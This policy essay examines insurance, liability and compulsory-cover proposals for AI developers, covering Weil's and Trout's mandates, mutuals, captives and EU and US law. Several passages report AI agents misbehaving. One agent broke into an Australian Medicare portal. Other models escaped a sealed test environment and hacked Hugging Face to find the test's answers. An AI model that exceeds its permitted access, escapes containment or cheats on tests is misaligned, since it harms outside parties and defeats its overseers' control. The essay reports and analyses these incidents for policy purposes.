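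A faulty update could also cause many losses at once for a carmaker's insurer, but an AI model may be running in hospitals, banks and law firms at the same time. In *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report by the Washington think tank CSIS, Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said that insurers can't afford one provider's mistake becoming "1,000 or 10,000 losses".

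### Who would pay for the Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked the agent, an internal version without the usual safeguards of its public models, to research spending on medicines. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent tried and failed to get private data from a different health agency. It then got the portal's server to follow its instructions without a password, read some internal files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

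*When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup* (Stone, 2026) reports that 54 days passed between the breach and its discovery, and another 30 before OpenAI told the government. OpenAI sent its warning to an e-mail address meant for tips from the public. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, then had to confirm the flaw, investigate and make repairs at public expense.

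OpenAI had developed the agent, deployed it and given it its instructions, so shared control was not a complication. Making OpenAI pay would still be hard. In Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026), the lawyer Blaine Hattie explains that an agent isn't a legal person and so can't have criminal intent. A prosecutor would have to prove that whoever deployed it had intent or knowledge.

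A claim for damages wouldn't necessarily require intent. The law firm Mallesons expects that Australian organisations will often be liable for what their agents do, under consumer, contract, privacy or negligence law. But Services Australia does not appear to have had a relevant contract with OpenAI, and the agent apparently saw no personal information, so negligence seems the most likely claim. Australian courts are reluctant to award damages in negligence for purely financial losses, which probably include the cost of staff time.

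Suppose the response cost $2 million and a court ordered OpenAI to repay it. A company of OpenAI's size might well have a deductible larger than that, so insurers might pay nothing. If OpenAI owed nothing, Australian taxpayers would pay. The government largely insures itself through a fund called Comcover, so a claim would only move the cost from one part of government to another.

Compulsory liability insurance would not have changed this, because a liability insurer pays only what its customer legally owes. An outside insurer might have helped before the breach by asking why an agent without its usual safeguards had such free access to the internet. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that preventing such hacks can be as simple as disconnecting the computer. An agent that researches public spending needs some access to the web, but OpenAI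 could have restricted what the agent did there. Employees of a captive insurer could have raised the same concern, but only with their own parent company.

A month later, OpenAI models, again running without their safeguards, escaped from a sealed environment during a hacking test. They broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the test's answers. CSIS reports that Hugging Face had little leverage because it had no contract with OpenAI. Hugging Face asked for a full log of the agents' actions and $100 million in computing power for community defences, but OpenAI had not agreed.

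Political pressure seems to have had more effect than the threat of claims. White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to Australian members of parliament in October and described new safeguards. The government now plans an AI safety regulator that could penalise companies for failing to report incidents quickly. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that officials have also suggested a new offence for developers that don't take reasonable steps to stop their models from causing harm. That would largely avoid the problem of proving intent.

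### What insurers cover today

Many business policies don't mention AI, so they may cover it even though the insurer hasn't charged for it. Insurers call this silent cover. In July 2026 the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), working with researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic, estimated that silent cover made up more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents. AIUC sells cover designed for AI, so it benefits if insurers and their customers find that figure alarming.

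Insurers are reducing their exposure by excluding AI-related claims. CSIS counts more than 60 property and casualty insurers that filed for such exclusions in 2026, and cites an April report that state regulators had approved over 80% of these requests. One insurer, W.R. Berkley, proposed to exclude claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a customer could lose cover even if someone only alleged that it had used AI. The Insurance Services Office, which writes standard wording for American policies, introduced exclusions for generative AI in 2025 and was drafting new ones for agents by July 2026. AIG sought permission to exclude AI-related claims but said it had no current plans to do so.

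The Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, compared 14 AI risks with eight kinds of business insurance. It found cover available for 13 of the 112 combinations and limited cover for another nine. These counts overstate the gap because a company needs only one policy to cover each risk, and some combinations, such as employment insurance and patent disputes, aren't expected to match. Product liability policies generally still cover injuries caused by defective AI.

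A few insurers sell policies written for AI. Munich Re has offered one since 2018. It agrees an accuracy target with the customer and pays if the system falls short. Armilla, backed by Lloyd's syndicates, covers poor performance, false outputs and breaches of regulations up to $25 million. AIUC offers up to $50 million. An insurer that pays when a system performs badly has good reason to test it first, so these policies could put useful pressure on the companies that buy them. But a performance guarantee mainly compensates a business whose AI doesn't work, rather than people the AI harms. The limits are also small, and even AIUC's largest policy would cover only half of what Hugging Face requested.

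OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google themselves promise to cover their business customers against claims that their models infringed someone's intellectual property. For most other losses, OpenAI's standard business terms limit what it owes to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. A hospital that paid OpenAI $200,000 a year for an agent could recover at most $200,000 if the agent deleted records and caused a $5 million loss. The Medical Republic's *Who's accountable when your AI health assistant gets it wrong?* gives lower limits for consumers, of $100 for OpenAI and $500 for Google.

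George Priest's theory of warranties explains some of this. A copyright claim often depends on the developer's training data, which the customer can't control, but the customer can decide whether an agent may delete records. However, the same limit applies even when the developer's own mistake caused the deletion. People outside the contract haven't agreed to these terms and can still sue the developer, but they would have to show that the developer was responsible.

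The largest developers also have trouble buying insurance. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, arranged through Aon. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, five times OpenAI's reported cover, from its own funds to settle a copyright case. Both companies have reportedly considered setting up captives, which Microsoft, Meta and Google already use for some online risks. As with manufacturers in the 1980s, the reason may be limits on what outside insurers will sell more than a wish to avoid scrutiny.

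### Insurers instead of hired auditors

Several American proposals would have government-licensed private auditors check AI developers. The law professor Gabriel Weil argued in AI Frontiers in July 2026 that developers would choose whichever auditor was most lenient. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit-rating agencies faced similar pressure to be lenient because they competed for business from the issuers whose securities they rated. The government could withdraw a lenient auditor's licence, but it would need much of the expertise it was relying on auditors to provide in order to recognise leniency.

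Weil would instead require developers to carry liability insurance. The government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay, while the insurers would assess the AI. Insurers could still hire the same specialists, who would then answer to a company that loses money if they are wrong. The insurer could also refuse to renew a policy until the developer fixed a problem.

Each policy would last a year and cover the developer's whole business instead of a single model. The insurer would base its price on things it can observe before any claim, such as the computing power used to train a model, its safety test results and how widely people use it. A much larger training run or the release of a model that anyone can download and modify would trigger a new assessment. Developers would pay more for systems that are hard to evaluate, which would give them a reason to be open with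 their insurer.

Weil would also require insurers to disclose their risk assessments and hold them liable for false ones. This requirement would do more than any other part of the proposal to stop developers and insurers from hiding risk data. Regulators could compare each assessment with what later happened, and other insurers could challenge optimistic assessments if they were allowed to see them. Insurers might respond with vague assessments, so the law would need to specify what they must estimate.

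Weil doesn't say whether a developer could use its own captive insurer. Weil's argument implies that it shouldn't, because a captive's money comes from the developer. A captive could be a weaker check than the auditors Weil criticises, because auditors have other clients and can lose their licences.

### Trout's two mandates and what they would cost

Trout, who works for AIUC, compares a bad insurance mandate with a better one. Under the bad one, many developers and deployers would need about $100 million of cover for a wide range of harms. Insurers would compete for the business, exclude catastrophes where they could and learn about the risks mostly from claims as they came in. The largest developers would use their own captive insurers, so the mandate would have the least effect on the companies with the most powerful models.

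A better insurance mandate would apply only to a few leading developers and to specific catastrophes, such as the failure of critical infrastructure or an attack with biological weapons. Each developer would need at least about $2 billion of cover from an insurer with a high credit rating. A pure captive, an insurer that the developer owns and that covers only the developer's own risks, would not qualify.

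| | Weil's mandate | Trout's broad mandate | Trout's narrow mandate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must be insured | AI developers | Many developers and deployers | A few leading developers |
| Cover required | A minimum set by the government | About $100 million | About $2 billion or more |
| Harms covered | Those that private insurers can afford | Many, with exclusions allowed | Named catastrophes |
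| Can a developer use its own captive? | Not stated | Yes | No |
| Who judges the risk | Competing insurers | Competing insurers and captives | Probably one mutual or pool |

After talking to insurers, Trout estimates that a few hundred million dollars of this cover would cost 6% to 10% of the limit each year. At those rates, $300 million of cover would cost $18 million to $30 million. The same amount of typical cyber insurance, at 0.05% to 0.5%, would cost $150,000 to $1.5 million. If the premium covered only expected claims, Trout's rates would imply a full payout about every 10 to 17 years. Insurers may not think a disaster is that likely, since much of the price probably reflects their uncertainty and the capital they would have to set aside.

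A developer that raises billions of dollars could easily afford this, which limits how much the premium can influence its decisions. Suppose an insurer offers to cut its rate from 10% to 6% if the developer tests agents more carefully before releasing them. That would save the developer $12 million a year. But if the extra tests delayed a product that earns $100 million a month by one week, the developer would lose about $23 million in revenue, so the discount alone might not persuade it.

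Where insurance is mandatory, an insurer has more power if it can refuse cover altogether, because the developer would then have to make changes or stop. A captive insurer is very unlikely to refuse its own parent company, so barring captives may matter more than getting the price exactly right.

At the same rates, $2 billion of cover would cost $120 million to $200 million a year, but Trout thinks insurers would probably not sell much more than $500 million. Trout therefore proposes encouraging developers to form a mutual insurer and, if they don't, requiring ordinary insurers to share the risk through a pool called a joint underwriting association. A mutual should be cheaper because it returns any surplus to its members, which gives developers a reason to form one before the government imposes the pool.

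### Whether a mutual escapes the conflict

A mutual would also belong to the developers it insures, but they would share each other's losses. Suppose five developers share all losses equally, and one of them could save $10 million a year by skipping a precaution that prevents $20 million of expected claims. With a well-funded captive, that developer would bear the whole $20 million and should take the precaution. In the mutual, it would bear only $4 million, so it would prefer to skip the precaution. The other four would bear the remaining $16 million and have good reason to object.

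A mutual therefore weakens each member's own incentive and relies on the other members to compensate. They could charge a careless member more or threaten to expel it, but only if they knew what it was doing. Trout suggests that developers could lend engineers to the mutual, as nuclear operators have done with their inspection body. That may be harder in AI because developers compete directly, whereas nuclear operators mostly sold power in separate regions. An engineer who inspected a rival's unreleased model could learn valuable secrets, and a member might exaggerate a danger to delay a competitor. Permanent staff who work for none of the members would reduce both problems.

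Inspection by other members protects the public less when the whole industry wants to take the same risk. If all five developers want to release agents that act without asking permission, none of them has much reason to push the mutual insurer to object. They would care about harm to a gym customer or a foreign government agency only as far as the law made them pay for it.

Trout acknowledges a related problem with any insurer that covers a whole industry. Courts often decide whether a company was negligent by comparing its conduct with normal practice in its industry. If the insurer funded research that raised this standard, more of its customers could be liable for not meeting it, so the insurer might prefer not to raise it. Trout's solution is strict liability, under which developers would pay for the harm they cause whether or not they were careless.

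A mutual could therefore restrain one reckless developer better than a captive could, but it could not restrain an industry whose members all accept too much risk. Weil's proposed duty to disclose risk assessments would be a useful check, as would outside reinsurers if they carried a large enough share of the losses. A compulsory pool would be more independent because outside insurers would pay the claims, though Trout expects it to charge more and do less to prevent accidents.

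### Objections to compulsory insurance

The record of cyber insurance is the best evidence against these proposals. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff studied that record in 2025. As CSIS summarises their findings, insurers competed on price and breadth of cover instead of making customers more secure. Insurers set shallow security requirements and enforced them inconsistently. They also reimbursed ransoms, which may have helped finance more attacks.

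Trout replies that insurers can require specific precautions even when they can't price them, just as some cyber insurers require customers to use more than a password to log in. Insurers can also charge according to a developer's size and the industries that use its products. This might discourage a developer from expanding too fast, but two developers of the same size would pay the same premium even if one was much more careful. A single specialist insurer would at least have no less demanding competitor to lose customers to. Losing customers in this way was a large part of the problem in cyber insurance.

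Even a specialist would need better information than cyber insurers had. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re concluded in June 2026 that insurers couldn't properly evaluate the most advanced models, partly because developers restrict access to them and partly because the models score too highly on public tests for the results to be informative. Schwarcz and Wolff propose that regulators require standardised incident reports instead of waiting for insurers to collect the data. This seems worth doing whether or not insurance becomes compulsory.

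Some disasters may be impossible to price. Weil points out that insurers covered satellites before they had any record of losses, and nuclear reactors before one had melted down. An insurer needs only a price at which it is willing to offer coverage. But Weil accepts that this doesn't work for the largest disasters. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, about 8,000 times Trout's $2 billion limit. An insurer with that limit would lose no more in a $16 trillion disaster than in a $2 billion one, so it would have no financial reason to stop the smaller disaster from becoming the larger one.

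Weil replies that the same precautions often prevent both smaller and much larger harms. Better containment might have stopped the agents that broke into Hugging Face, and it would also help stop a much more dangerous agent. This argument is convincing for agents that escape their developer's control, but less so for a model that follows harmful instructions, such as one that helps someone make a biological weapon, because an insurer might get little warning of that danger from smaller claims.

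Weil proposes that courts use punitive damages after a near miss to charge developers for the risk of harms that no insurer could pay for. If a breach like the one in Australia had a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $10 billion of harm, the expected harm would be $10 million, and a court could charge the developer that much even if the actual damage was trivial. The estimate would be very uncertain, but ignoring the danger would mean treating the expected harm as zero.

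The shortage of insurance is a more immediate obstacle. If nobody will sell the required cover, a mandate would effectively ban the agents it applies to. Weil thinks an unaffordable premium should make a developer slow down or change direction. Trout calls a complete halt for lack of insurance a pyrrhic victory, and wants the mutual or the pool ready to supply the cover. But a mutual funded only by its members wouldn't bring in new capital. If five developers each paid in $400 million, the mutual would hold $2 billion for victims, but one disaster could use it all.

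A government could promise to pay for losses above a certain level, as the United States does for terrorism. CSIS recommends that Congress prepare a similar backstop for AI. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio has called for compulsory insurance on the nuclear model, but CSIS notes that reactors are few and at known sites, whereas a faulty AI model could cause losses in thousands of businesses. It would be harder to decide which losses came from the same accident. Developers might also take more risks if they didn't pay for the backstop.

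A badly designed mandate would be hardest on small firms. If the 6% rate also applied to $100 million of cover, each firm would pay $6 million a year, which could be more than a start-up earns. Its largest competitors could meet the same requirement through captives. The amount of cover required could instead depend on how much a developer does. Trout's narrow mandate would avoid most of the burden on small firms by exempting them, but a small deployer whose agent harmed a stranger might then have neither insurance nor enough money to pay compensation.

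Private insurance could also make governments less willing to regulate AI. Trout takes this concern seriously but thinks insurance and regulation can work together. For example, car insurers lobbied the government to require airbags. The threat of regulation can also make private inspectors stricter, as it did in the nuclear industry. Australia's plans suggest that governments won't necessarily leave regulation to insurers, because the country's proposed regulator would rely on penalties and independent tests of AI models.

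### What the law requires so far

In October 2020, the European Parliament proposed compulsory insurance for operators of high-risk AI systems. Its draft would have made operators pay for harm even if they had not been careless, up to €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for property damage, and required them to carry insurance for those amounts. A company's existing insurance fund would have met the requirement if it covered the same amounts, which might have let large companies insure themselves.

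The European Parliament can't introduce legislation itself. When the European Commission proposed its own AI liability law in 2022, it left out compulsory insurance and focused on making fault easier to prove. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025.

The EU's new product liability rules, which start to apply in December 2026, treat software, including AI, as a product, so an injured person can claim for a defect without proving that the developer was careless. But the rules compensate only individuals, so the owners of the Medicare portal and Hugging Face's servers couldn't have used them to recover their costs even if those systems had been in Europe. The rules also don't require developers to carry insurance, so victims still depend on the developer having enough money to pay them. Andrea Bertolini, a law professor quoted by CSIS, thinks the reform keeps the limitations that made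 the old rules largely ineffective.

American lawmakers have shown more interest in auditors than in insurance. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed organisations to audit how they manage risk. Connecticut has approved a pilot in which certification by such an organisation would help a company defend itself in court. A California bill, SB 813, would have gone further by protecting certified developers from some lawsuits, but it failed. As Weil describes them, none of these three measures requires insurance.

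Weil thinks an amendment to the FRONTIER Act could connect its audits to compulsory insurance. The amendment would have to specify whether developers could meet the requirement with coverage from a captive, an insurer they own themselves. California's rule for autonomous vehicles accepts a certificate of self-insurance for its $5 million requirement. If Congress copied that approach, the largest AI developers could comply without an outside insurer examining their models.
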